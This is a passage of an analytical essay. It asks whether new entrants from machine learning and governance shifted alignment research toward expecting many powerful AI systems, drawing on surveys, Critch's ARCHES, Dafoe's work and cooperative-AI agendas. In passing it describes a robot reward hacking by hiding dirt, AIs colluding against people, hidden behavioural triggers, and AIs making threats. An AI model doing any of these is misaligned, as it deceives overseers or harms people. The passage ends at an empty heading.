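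The formula would count this as composition, but it doesn't quite fit the composition hypothesis, because these academics did not bring anything into the field by moving. The field's organisers (or the people running the survey) redefined it to include them. The change may still affect the field later, if the academics start to review its papers, win its grants and teach its students.

Surveys of philosophers have run into this problem. *What Philosophers Believe*, a Daily Nous post about a large 2020 survey of the profession, was corrected to say that the results can't be compared directly with those from 2009 because the survey population had changed. PhilPeople, which hosts the results, therefore offers three narrower comparisons between the two years, using comparable departments, the same departments, and the same people. If answers changed more within the same departments than among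 the same people, hiring and departures are a likely reason.

Alignment research has had at least one shift like this, when the yearly review of technical work widened its search in 2024.

### What happened when star scientists died

The physicist Max Planck expressed the composition hypothesis in its purest form when he remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, report that earlier studies gave little support to the related idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. They tested Planck's remark on more ordinary science by measuring who entered a subfield after a leading figure died.

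Azoulay and colleagues identified 452 eminent life scientists, or "stars", who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life, they used a search algorithm from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, to gather other papers on the same topic into a small subfield. The algorithm relies on keywords, titles and abstracts, and ignores who cited or worked with whom, so it does not inherently favour the star's associates. This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. They also built 31,142 subfields in the same way around similar papers by stars who were still alive, then compared how the two sets developed after the death.

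After a star scientist died, the number of papers in the subfield by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everybody else rose by 8.6 per cent. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its mainstream questions but drew on literature from outside it. Their additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and the increase for papers in the top 1 per cent by citations was about 38 per cent.

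Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because the prospect of challenging a towering figure was enough to put them off. Hardly any of the stars controlled money or journals directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the main US funder, and another three were journal editors. Entry by non-collaborators rose by about 13 per cent after the death of a star with above-median citations. After the deaths of other stars it rose by only about 4 per cent, an estimate compatible with zero. The rise also tended to be smaller where the star's surviving collaborators held influential positions, although this is only a correlation.

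So newcomers can redirect a field, and incumbents can affect whether newcomers come. The effect is modest, though. Co-authors wrote roughly 11 per cent of a subfield's papers at the time of the death, and these changes would reduce that to about 8 per cent. The study also measures publications and grants rather than beliefs, so it is closest to the studied number. A former co-author who stopped publishing on a topic may have changed her mind or just lost a collaborator.

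The design works because a scientist's death, particularly a sudden one, has little to do with the state of ideas in the subfield. No similarly unrelated event prompted people to enter alignment research, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom were still alive and publishing when the newcomers arrived. AI systems were improving, new arguments were circulating and funding was growing, and any of these changes could have affected both who came and what they thought. Researchers also have no matched alignment field without newcomers to use as a comparison.

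### The missing data

To do the calculation properly for alignment research, somebody would need:

- a list of the field's members in each year, under one fixed rule, with the dates when they joined and left
- a question about the expected number of powerful AI systems, in the same words each time, and separate questions about the studied and desired numbers
- answers from the same people on at least three occasions
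- each entrant's discipline, their view on arrival, and what they believed before they met the field's arguments
- answers from people who left, and from people in the same disciplines who never joined
- a record of who paid for each person's work, and when

No public dataset appears to come close to this, even for the repeated question about the number of systems.

The closest available example is a panel survey of machine-learning researchers about AI progress. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) followed up with all 352 people who had answered a 2016 survey. About three years after that survey, 84 replied, and 49 of their replies could be matched to the same person's earlier answers. The people who replied were broadly similar to those who didn't, but even with a random sample of 49, a percentage would have a margin of error of up to 14 points either way, almost as large as the incumbents'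 15-point shift in the invented example.

Effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and overlaps with alignment research, has surveyed its members repeatedly. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports about 1,850 respondents to the 2024 survey. But repeated surveys can't distinguish new members from changed minds if they don't follow individuals. When climate change overtook AI risk as a top priority in 2019, the *EA Survey 2019 Series* could not determine whether existing members had changed their preferences, new members had different ones, or the survey had reached a different mix of people.

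These surveys also suggest that the gap between newcomers and veterans can change over time. *Have EA priorities changed over time* (2017) reports that newcomers were less favourable to global poverty as a cause than veterans in the 2015 survey, but more favourable in the 2017 survey. Likewise, any gap between newcomers and veterans in alignment research today might have been absent or reversed when most of the newcomers arrived.

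Small differences in wording can also spoil a comparison. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* discusses why its results differed from those of a 2020 survey. One survey asked how promising each cause was, while the other seems to have asked how many resources each should get. A respondent can rate every cause as very promising, but giving more resources to one leaves less for the others.

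Without a panel, people rely on their impressions. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel was "pretty confident" that average views among effective altruists concerned with the long-term future had shifted over three years, with less belief in discontinuous progress. He warned that his experience might not be representative. Even if he was right about the average, he could have seen that shift because his colleagues changed their minds or because he had different colleagues.

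## Did machine-learning researchers bring the assumption with them?

Enough machine-learning researchers have joined alignment research that they could have changed its average view, but most came from a discipline that trains and studies one model at a time, and they kept doing that. The few who arrived already thinking in terms of many systems were mainly specialists in how agents interact. The composition hypothesis also requires newcomers' views to differ from those of existing researchers, and the views of machine-learning researchers as a whole probably didn't.

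### How many people arrived

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical. If these estimates are accurate, the non-technical share rose from 25 to 45 per cent in three years.

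Some of that rise probably comes from better counting. McAleese also estimated growth at about 30 per cent a year for non-technical staff and 21 per cent for technical staff. At that rate, 100 non-technical people would have become about 220 by 2025, well short of 500. Applying both rates backwards from his 2025 totals gives a non-technical share of about 40 per cent in 2022. By that estimate, the field grew a great deal but its mix of staff changed only a little.

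The technical side of the field grew slowly until about 2020 and quickly afterwards. McAleese's list of technical organisations has 629 positions, of which only 56, or 9 per cent, are at organisations founded before 2015. An organisation's age is only a rough guide to when its staff joined the field, since old institutes also hire newcomers and the founder of a new one may have been reading Yudkowsky for years. But after a decade of slow growth, there were too few established researchers to fill more than a small part of the newer organisations.

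McAleese found the organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many staff they had. Commenters thought the technical figure was too low and parts of the non-technical one were too high. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that the list left out many Chinese groups and academics who don't call their work AI safety. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, guessed that only a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on relevant topics.

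The academics outside these organisations could outnumber everybody in them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 9,634 authors whose papers in the sample were all about safety. Only 1,233 of them had written more than one. A student with a single paper on robustness might count as part of the field by this measure without having considered how many powerful AI systems there will be. Including thousands of such people would greatly change the field's membership, but it might add more people with no view on the question than people who favour either framing.

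### How they came in

A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 was a landmark in AI researchers' own efforts to make the technology safe, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, though a safety team can be younger than its company. By 2020, OpenAI and DeepMind both had groups working on the safety of AGI.

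The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also came out in 2016. It gave machine-learning researchers five problems they could work on with their usual methods. A cleaning robot can illustrate all five:

- negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase on its way to a spill
- reward hacking: it covers up the dirt so that its sensors register a clean floor
- scalable oversight: its owner has no time to check every room
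- safe exploration: while learning, it tries mopping a power socket
- robustness to distributional shift: it fails in a building unlike the ones it trained in

Each case involves only one robot. Roytburg and Miller describe the paper as turning Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's philosophical concerns into a technical agenda. They connect negative side effects, for example, with Bostrom's story of an AI that pursues paperclips at everybody's expense. If they are right, machine-learning researchers took over the founders' assumption of a single system along with their worries. But the same five problems could have come from ordinary machine learning, where a researcher is normally trying to fix one misbehaving model. Either way, machine-learning researchers did not bring in the many-system framing at this point.

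Most of the work that followed did not deal with multiple AIs either. Learning from human feedback, interpretability and robustness made up three-quarters of the company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, and research in these areas usually concerns a single model.

### The people Critch could persuade

The best testimony for the hypothesis comes from Andrew Critch, who wrote ARCHES, or *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), with David Krueger. They were concerned with "existential safety", meaning the prevention of human extinction and comparably bad outcomes. ARCHES distinguishes four arrangements by how many people or institutions an AI serves (its "principals") and how many AI systems there are:

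- single/single: one person with one assistant
- single/multi: one company with a fleet of delivery robots
- multi/single: a city council whose members share one planning system
- multi/multi: rival companies whose AI systems bargain with each other

The examples are only illustrations. The council's members may disagree bitterly about what the planning system should do, but there is still only one system. The many-system framing covers only the second and fourth arrangements. Critch was most concerned about the fourth, which combines disagreements between people with interactions between machines.

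In *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, a 2021 LessWrong post, Critch reported that he had found it much harder to interest people around the forum in multi/multi problems than to interest morally conscious AI researchers outside its circle. That circle included effective altruists and the rationality community, which had grown up around LessWrong. If the outside researchers then joined the field, a larger share of its researchers would be interested in many systems, even if nobody on LessWrong changed their mind.

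Critch also explained why the older community might resist. He wrote that its influential thinkers had avoided the topic for a time because they feared that discussing whose values powerful AI would serve would lead companies and governments to fight over it. Critch had sometimes kept quiet for this reason too. He argued that the policy no longer made sense by 2021, since companies and states were already competing and silence on LessWrong would not stop them.

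His second explanation came from graduate school. Between about 2010 and 2013, when he told fellow students that AI could threaten humanity's existence, they often asked who would decide how safe it should be, or whose values a safe AI would serve. These questions derailed the conversation so often that he became resistant to them. By 2015 he had come to think that conflicts between the people and institutions with a stake in AI were part of the danger. When he raised these conflicts with others who worried about extinction, they resisted as he once had.

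Critch thought the older community had also become attached to a simplification. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2015 research agenda dealt with one AI serving one principal. This was a sensible place to start, because mathematicians approach a confusing subject through its simplest nontrivial case. Critch speculated that the institute's supporters then defended this choice too strongly because they were defending the whole subject against prominent sceptics such as Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

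A machine-learning professor who arrived in 2018 would have had none of this history, which makes Critch's claim plausible. But he labelled it as personal experience, and the two groups may have differed in ways unrelated to their assumptions. Somebody outside the field can agree that a risk deserves attention and return to their own research, while a LessWrong user who agrees may feel obliged to change what they work on. LessWrong users have probably also heard more of the counterarguments.

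More importantly, Critch had to persuade the outside researchers, which would have been unnecessary if they had already held the many-system framing. His experience fits a mixture of the composition and argument hypotheses, in which an argument changes minds but works better on newcomers. It also concerns what researchers should pay attention to, so it is evidence about how many AIs they study rather than how many they expect.

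### Christiano's comparison

Paul Christiano replied under the post that the older community already thought about many AIs far more than ordinary AI researchers did. His rough estimate was that less than 2 per cent of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, were about situations with several AI systems. He guessed that the share was 10 to 20 per cent for work by effective altruists and rationalists. Their work on several AIs included game theory between AIs, ways to avoid failed bargains, and designs that would let one organisation reassure another about its AI.

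He did not publish a count, and his broad definition would include forum posts that Delaney and colleagues or the yearly reviews of technical work would have left out. But the gap would remain even if he were wrong by a fairly large margin. Critch accepted the comparison but said he had meant to compare the community with the skilled people who would actually shape the future, and that average machine-learning researchers were a much lower standard.

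For the composition hypothesis, however, average machine-learning researchers are the right comparison. Suppose 15 per cent of the older community's work concerned many systems, and the community doubled by adding machine-learning researchers at random, 2 per cent of whose work did. The combined figure would fall to 8.5 per cent. Real entrants are not a random sample, and people interested in interactions between AIs may have been more likely to join. But they would have had to be more than five times as common among the entrants as at NeurIPS for their share of entrants to reach even 10 per cent, the bottom of Christiano's range.

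Christiano added that the older community had done all this despite unusual beliefs about technology, most of which he did not share, that implied a world with one dominant power. Its members expected one system, yet they did more work on multiple systems than their colleagues in machine learning did. If incumbents simply studied the number of systems they expected, we would see the opposite.

Christiano also thought that Critch had conflated thinking about how conflict could stop everybody from getting things they all want with trying to change who holds power. In Christiano's experience, alignment researchers did a lot of the first and avoided the second. Some of the resistance Critch met may therefore have been a dislike of politics, which a researcher can have regardless of how many AI systems they expect.

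### Critch's ratings of ten research areas

In 2020, Critch published ratings of ten areas of AI research, scoring each on how much it would help existential safety and how neglected it was, with a forecast for 2030. He also marked an area "zero" if the simplest version of the research involved no human. He wrote that about half his motivation was a concern that progress on alignment, which usually deals with one person and one AI, would not be enough.

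| Research area | Humans/AIs | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar inputs | zero/single | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (the mathematics of agents and their decisions) | zero/single | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several AIs together by trial and reward) | zero/multi | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
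| Preference learning (inferring what people want) | single/single | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | single/single | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | single/single | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | single/single | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | multi/single | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
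| Accountability | multi/multi | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

If new machine-learning researchers had brought the many-AI framing with them, the many-AI areas should have become less neglected as these researchers arrived. Those areas did become less neglected, but more slowly than the single-AI areas. The eight single-AI areas and the two many-AI areas both had an average neglect score of 6.5 in 2015. By 2020 the single-AI average had fallen to 4.4, and the many-AI average only to 5.5. The largest falls, of four points each, were in preference learning and fairness.

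This evidence is weak. Critch called the scores entirely subjective, he scored 2015 in hindsight, and an average of only two areas shows little. He also labelled each area by the simplest arrangement it applies to, so a technique for interpreting one model counts as single-AI even when someone uses it to check a network of models.

The single-AI label can be misleading. Critch applied it to agent foundations, but he valued that research because society would contain so many artificial agents, which is a reason to study one agent very carefully. For example, if AI systems carry out an operation a million times, and a disaster on any one occasion would be unacceptable, each operation would need to be about 99.99994 per cent safe to give even a 55 per cent chance of avoiding disaster.

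Critch expected multi-agent reinforcement learning to attract so many researchers that its neglect would fall to zero by 2030, but he gave it only 2 out of 10 for helpfulness. He thought companies would mostly use it to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines, which might themselves be a danger, and that better cooperation between machines could also help them collude against people. He saw more promise in getting AIs from separate developers to cooperate when their goals compete. So a specialist in training many agents could bring a many-system topic into alignment research without thinking of those systems as a risk.

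### Generalists, specialists and their backgrounds

Any specialists who brought the many-system framing with them were a small part of the influx. In McAleese's list, 11 of the 629 positions (under 2 per cent) are under "multi-agent alignment", with eight in the group led by Vincent Conitzer and three at a company called Softmax. Organisations under "interpretability" have 122. The list identifies 13 university groups by the academic who leads them, and only Conitzer's is in the multi-agent category.

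However, the list gives each organisation only one label, so it misses multi-agent work in groups that mainly study something else. It puts Krueger's 15 people under reinforcement learning safety, even though Krueger co-wrote ARCHES. Counting his entire group as multi-agent would raise that category's share to about 4 per cent, which is almost certainly too high.

Researchers don't divide neatly into established ones who study one AI and newcomers who study many. ARCHES, a research agenda for many AI systems, has two authors with different backgrounds. Krueger is a machine-learning academic, now a professor at the University of Montreal. Critch was already worried about extinction from AI as a graduate student in the early 2010s and later held a post at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By his own account, he had once resisted the questions he now wanted others to ask, so at least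 one of the two authors was already in the field and changed his mind.

Conitzer is a better example of what the composition hypothesis predicts. In 2020, Critch already listed Conitzer's group, then at Duke University, among the main sources of agent foundations research, and McAleese dates its appearance as an alignment group to 2022. By contrast, the groups of academics such as Jacob Steinhardt, David Bau and Sharon Li appear under general safety, interpretability and the safety of language models. All of them are university researchers, so being an academic can't explain the difference. Their earlier specialisms probably explain more of it, but this is tentative because it rests on only a handful of names.

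### Whether entrants changed the culture or absorbed it

Newcomers can also lose the assumptions they bring. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues studied how the field passes on its ideas. They examined its epistemic culture, or shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge, in web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography and draws from it a warning about monoculture, in which a close-knit group with its own jargon comes to think alike.

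Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student society, reads *Superintelligence* and follows debates on the forums. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads the forums' safety papers in the evenings. Ahmed and colleagues say this approximates a real path into the field. Anybody who follows it reads *Superintelligence*, the best-known case for a single dominant AI, before doing any research, and will probably arrive already sharing the incumbents' picture. Such a person would count as a new entrant by date but would not add to a composition effect.

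The study set out to describe how one community sustains itself, and it deliberately left out neighbouring communities. It can show the routes by which ideas travel, but not what proportion of newcomers adopt them. It appeared in a special issue on AI and power. The issue's editors told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that contributors had reviewed one another's papers and that several of the papers had struggled to get published elsewhere. These reviewers shared a critical view of the industry, although that doesn't make the description of the forums wrong.

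In the same conversation, Ahmed described some computer science professors who seemed to absorb very little of the culture. They had taken money from the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived funder with ties to effective altruism, to buy out a term's teaching. They treated it like any other grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. A professor like that may bring in the assumptions of their own discipline, and most of machine learning still assumes one model at a time. By May 2025 Ahmed had moved on to interviewing alignment researchers, and she planned to present preliminary findings at the talk announced in the Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025). Interviews could help distinguish researchers who absorbed the culture from those who only took the money.

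Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a related argument about the whole field. Researchers worried about extinction built their own system of training, funding and publication because universities were slow and, until recently, mostly saw them as fringe. As a result, according to the article, a small group hears too little outside criticism and can mistake its own consensus for truth. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a research team called Dovetail, said it was much easier to take on somebody he already knew. Even researchers who work on alignment professionally must win the trust of existing members before they can join the Alignment Forum.

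These habits would favour newcomers who already think like incumbents. The article relies on examples and interviews, one of them anonymous, and has no data on how common the habits are. Its publisher discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is also a major funder of the field. The article doesn't discuss how many AI systems researchers expect, but it does describe a case in which alignment research influenced academics. When interpretability became popular, researchers in natural language processing took it up, partly because students wanted supervisors and funders wanted people to fund. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed its popularity to Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grant-makers. Established academics changed their research topic as they came in, usually to the inner workings of one model.

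Roytburg and Miller found that 73.5 per cent of the collaborations involving safety researchers in their network were with other safety specialists. But they included only papers on safety or ethics, so the figure shows how rarely safety researchers work with ethicists. It leaves out papers that safety researchers wrote with colleagues from the rest of machine learning.

*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociology conference paper, reports that researchers with hybrid credentials connect universities with AI companies, and describes AI safety as a "trading zone" between them. Ideas can move in both directions through these researchers. A student who enters the field through the forums and a training programme has to please a mentor and find a first job, so will tend to take on the field's existing questions. A professor with an established game theory group has much less reason to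 give up her own research questions.

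## Did governance and social-science researchers bring it?

Governance and social-science researchers got the field thinking about many actors, but these were mostly companies and countries competing to build AI, not AI systems. The idea of many powerful AI systems was already in the field when they arrived. Robin Hanson, one of its early advocates, is an economist, so social scientists may well lean towards the idea, but he was arguing for it before AI governance was a field.

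The hypothesis is plausible because these disciplines start with many actors. Students of international relations learn that no world government can stop one country from attacking another, so each country's choices depend on what it expects the others to do. Economists explain prices by the behavior of many buyers and sellers, and people who study institutions ask how laws and customs change the way people treat each other. Somebody with this training would be unlikely to start by studying a single AI with no rivals.

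There are also enough governance researchers that they could shift the field's average view. McAleese estimates that 45 per cent of the field is non-technical. If that group were 30 percentage points more likely than technical researchers to expect many powerful systems, it would raise the field's average by about 14 points. The best-known governance researchers' writings from when they joined and soon after give some idea of whether they brought such a difference with them.

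### Many developers, one AI

Suppose five companies are racing to build a superintelligent AI, and each skimps on testing for fear of coming second. One of them wins, and its AI improves so fast that the other four never catch up. A researcher who studies this race is studying several developers, but may still agree with Yudkowsky that it ends with only one powerful AI. A single developer with no competitors could also produce many systems, by selling millions of copies of its AI to businesses that compete with each other.

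Governance work often assumes only that many developers are competing, which can be true whether they end up producing one powerful AI or many. For example, a treaty that slows a race would be just as useful whether the race had one winner or ten.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the best test case, because he did more than almost anyone to connect the field with social science. He wrote one of his early papers on the subject, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), with Bostrom and Carrick Flynn, and its first version dates from 2016. They assumed that superintelligence would arrive and asked what it would mean for public policy. Their "vector field" approach was to ask which way the prospect of superintelligence should move people from their current political views, without choosing between ideologies. For example,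 the special circumstances of superintelligence might be a reason for people to give economic equality more weight than they do now, however much that is.

One of these pushes is towards avoiding failures of global coordination. Developers who want to be first may spend less on safety and refuse to wait for tests. Bostrom and colleagues suggested strengthening international cooperation, but also that it might be better to prefer a path that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which that actor could use to stabilise the world in an emergency. This is close to Bostrom's earlier case for a good singleton. They also imagined large numbers of cheap AIs doing almost all human work, and worried that competition between countries would strip these digital workers of any protection. But the coordination problem they described is mainly between human developers and governments.

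Bostrom may have been responsible for that framing. But Dafoe's own work from the same period is similar. In a 2017 talk to effective altruists in Boston, Dafoe presented superhuman AI as a problem of international politics that needed a "grand strategy". Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda, asked readers to imagine a leading lab that realises it could, with a big push, gain superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations and persuasion within 6 to 24 months. He listed four sources of catastrophe:

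- rulers who use AI to make their power almost impossible to overthrow
- war between great powers
- superhuman AI that does not share human values, which is more likely if labs and countries are racing
- competition that repeatedly forces everybody to choose between what they value and what keeps them powerful

This list clearly reflects an international relations scholar's training. But a reader who expected one AI to outgrow all others could accept the list without changing their mind.

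### Dafoe's three perspectives

Two years later, Dafoe (2020) distinguished three ways of thinking about advanced AI, one of which was about many AI systems. The essay, *AI Governance*, has the same main title as the agenda.

The superintelligence perspective focuses on an AI agent far more capable than any human. Dafoe associated it with Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, and thought it most illuminating if AI takes off quickly. The AI ecology perspective focuses on a diverse, worldwide population of AI systems. Some may resemble agents, while others are more like services or corporations, and they may exceed human abilities only in combination. The general-purpose technology perspective compares AI to steam power or electricity. In this view, AI can transform society without being powerful or resembling an agent, because even mundane systems can make surveillance cheaper,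 reduce workers' share of income or shift military power.

Dafoe remarked that the third perspective is the closest to that of most economists and policy analysts. If so, they are unlikely to have brought in the many-system framing, which corresponds to the second. Someone who takes the third perspective, and thinks of AI as being like electricity, has little reason to care how many powerful AI systems there are. Recruiting economists and policy analysts would make the single-system framing less common, but might not make the many-system framing more common. A survey that offered only "one" and "many" as answers would probably not show this, because people who think the question unimportant would tend to choose "many".

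Dafoe's concept of structural risk is also easy to confuse with the many-system framing. It covers dangers that come from the situation a technology creates for everybody, whereas people usually think of harm from technology as misuse that somebody intends or an accident that somebody should have prevented. The combustion engine, for example, led to urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change, and it is hard to blame any particular person or group for these.

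One of his examples is nuclear deterrence. Two nuclear powers may each feel safe because neither can find all the other's missiles. If AI gets good enough at analysing satellite images and undersea sensor data, both may start to fear a first strike and be quicker to launch. This could happen without either side wanting a war or making a technical mistake. The example involves two governments, but it doesn't require two powerful AI systems, or even one in Bostrom's sense. So when governance researchers call risk "structural" or "systemic", they are not necessarily predicting a world of many AIs.

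Dafoe recommended a broad portfolio in which none of the three perspectives replaced the others. He argued that the more weight people give to the ecology and general-purpose technology perspectives, the more the danger is spread over many scenarios, and the more the field needs people who understand existing institutions. He wanted the field to become a "Metropolis", densely connected to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an "Island". He also estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research came from things other than its written results, such as bringing in diverse expertise and training new people.

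Dafoe argued that uncertainty about which picture is right was a reason to recruit social scientists. To the extent that they came for this reason, an argument about the number and nature of AI systems changed who worked in the field. That complicates the composition hypothesis, which holds that new people changed the field's view of AI.

Dafoe also wrote in the essay that many longtermists, who prioritize humanity's long-run future, came to AI governance from the superintelligence perspective. They started with the founders' picture, like the computer science student whom Ahmed and colleagues imagined.

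### Where Dafoe found the ecology perspective

Dafoe credited the ecology perspective to Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, about an economy of machine agents, and to Drexler's work on AI services. Neither man was a newcomer, and Drexler had been publishing on future technologies since the 1980s. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn thanked both men for comments on their paper, so Dafoe was in touch with them before he wrote the essay. Dafoe also credited a 2004 paper by Bostrom for the idea that competition could wear away human values, which the essay extends to autonomous AIs as competitors.

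Academics normally cite whoever published an idea first, so these credits do not prove that Dafoe learned it from them. His earlier research may have led him to it independently, or at least made him receptive. He said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, that before working on AI he had studied great-power politics and technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change more than people's choices do. His version of determinism relies on competition. Many groups can ignore a new technology, but once one gains an advantage from it, the others have to adopt it or lose out.

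His example was Japan, which the sea protected for long enough that it could turn away from firearms and much of modern industry. When Western steamships arrived with cannon, the Japanese were too far behind to resist, and they set out to learn everything they could about Western technology. The same reasoning would apply if the competitors were AI systems.

However, Dafoe did not get this from the mainstream of his subject. He told 80,000 Hours that he started his PhD at Cornell, in a department prominent in the study of technology, where scholars regarded determinism as a straw man. They studied how particular people made particular decisions, while he wanted to explain large patterns across history. So even if Dafoe brought the many-actor view with him, it came from an unusual social scientist rather than from the ordinary assumptions of social science.

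### Cooperative AI

The strongest evidence for the composition hypothesis comes from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which Dafoe wrote with Hughes and six other co-authors, all seven affiliated with DeepMind. They argued that AI researchers had concentrated on making individual agents intelligent and should now work on helping groups of people and machines to cooperate.

They classified situations by how much the participants' interests agree. In a game of pure common interest, anything that helps one player helps the other. In a game of pure conflict, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to cooperate about. Most situations in life involve mixed motives, as when two firms both want a deal but disagree on the price. If two players have two options each and rank the possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority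 involve at least some common interest. Yet many of the most famous achievements of multi-agent AI, in chess, go and poker, were in games of pure conflict.

Dafoe and colleagues divided the necessary abilities into four classes, which self-driving cars can illustrate:

- understanding: the car works out that a pedestrian looking at a phone has not seen it
- communication: it warns the cars behind about debris on the road
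- commitment: it credibly promises to keep moving if another car lets it through, and not to stay in that car's lane
- institutions: a navigation app or a congestion charge makes all the drivers better off

Commitment matters even when everybody has full information. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each gains by cheating whatever the other does. If one of them can make a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other's best choice is to cooperate. AI systems might be able to make such promises in ways that people can't, for example through contracts written in software.

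The paper separates this work from alignment, which is the "vertical" problem of getting a machine to do what the person in charge of it wants. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" problems between parties whose wishes all count. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe shared Ngo's worry that faithful agents can still conflict, and his main example was war between great powers. He also mentioned the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs that each made sense on their own reacted to each other and briefly wiped out trillions of dollars on paper.

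His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that companies will develop cooperation anyway because it is useful, and that highly intelligent systems should be able to work it out for themselves. Dafoe replied that companies also have commercial reasons to work on alignment, and that the aim of research on either problem is to solve it sooner. He also doubted that greater intelligence would be enough. People can often judge each other because they have similar bodies, goals and histories, but an AI may have strange goals or a hidden trigger that completely changes its behaviour. If advanced AIs do turn out to cooperate very well, researchers could concentrate on aligning each one, and the case for studying many systems would be much weaker.

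Dafoe's favourite possible solution, which he credited to Carl Shulman, would lead back towards a single system. Two rival AIs could build a third together, each checking that the new AI had no hidden bias towards the other side, and their owners could then hand over decisions to it. If the new AI had the final say over everybody, it would be a singleton.

The paper describes its authors as especially immersed in deep learning and reinforcement learning, and attributes its heavy emphasis on multi-agent research, which goes back to the 1970s and 1980s, to the background of most of them. A footnote calls ARCHES an agenda "from the AI safety community", which suggests that the authors did not count their own paper as part of that community's work. They fit the composition hypothesis well, since they studied many agents before they had much to do with alignment. But most of them were specialists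 in multi-agent machine learning, like Conitzer, and only Dafoe came from a governance institute.

Social science seems to have contributed something more specific. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords to sort research on multi-agent situations, then compared which kinds different disciplines cited. About 10 to 15 per cent of the citations from machine learning and reinforcement learning were to research on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent from economics and 4 per cent from other multi-agent research. The keywords were only a rough guide, but if the pattern is right, a machine-learning researcher who read more economics would pay more attention to bargaining, trust and broken promises. That would change which interactions between AIs she studied, but perhaps not how many AIs she assumed. Even this focus was not new to computer science, where Sarit Kraus had called in 1997 for more research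 on mixed motives.

### Borrowing theories of war

Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, borrows more directly from political science. It aims to prevent conflict between transformative AI systems, meaning systems that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It lists international relations first among the fields it draws on, followed by game theory, behavioural economics, machine learning and two branches of philosophy.

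The agenda adapts a standard puzzle about why rational countries go to war. For example, two countries might both want a territory worth 100. The first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war for it, and each would lose 20 by fighting. On average, the first can expect 60 − 20 = 40 from a war, and the second 40 − 20 = 20. If they both trusted a simulator to pick the winner with the same odds, they could expect 60 and 40. Both would do better with the simulator, so if they fight, something must have prevented that deal. The two most likely obstacles are that the loser may not honour the result, and that each side has private information, which it may have reasons to misrepresent. AI systems might be able to overcome both by inspecting each other's code, or they might find new ways to make threats.

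This work is fully about many systems, since the AIs themselves are powerful and may come into conflict. But the agenda doesn't predict how many powerful AIs there will be, and treats the likely distribution of power as an open question. It slightly favors having one, at least initially, because a single dominant actor would have nobody left to fight, but it adds that scholars of international relations disagree about which distributions of power are safest.

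The motive for the work had little to do with academic training. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to reduce "s-risks", risks of suffering on a cosmic scale, and believes that some of the largest involve agents that cause suffering deliberately. For instance, an AI might threaten to do something terrible unless a rival gives way, and then carry out the threat. A threat needs a target, so people who worry about this will study more than one agent whatever they studied at university. The agenda also came out of effective altruism, not a politics department. Its theories of war entered the field through reading, so they would not show up in a count of new members.

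### Gradual disempowerment

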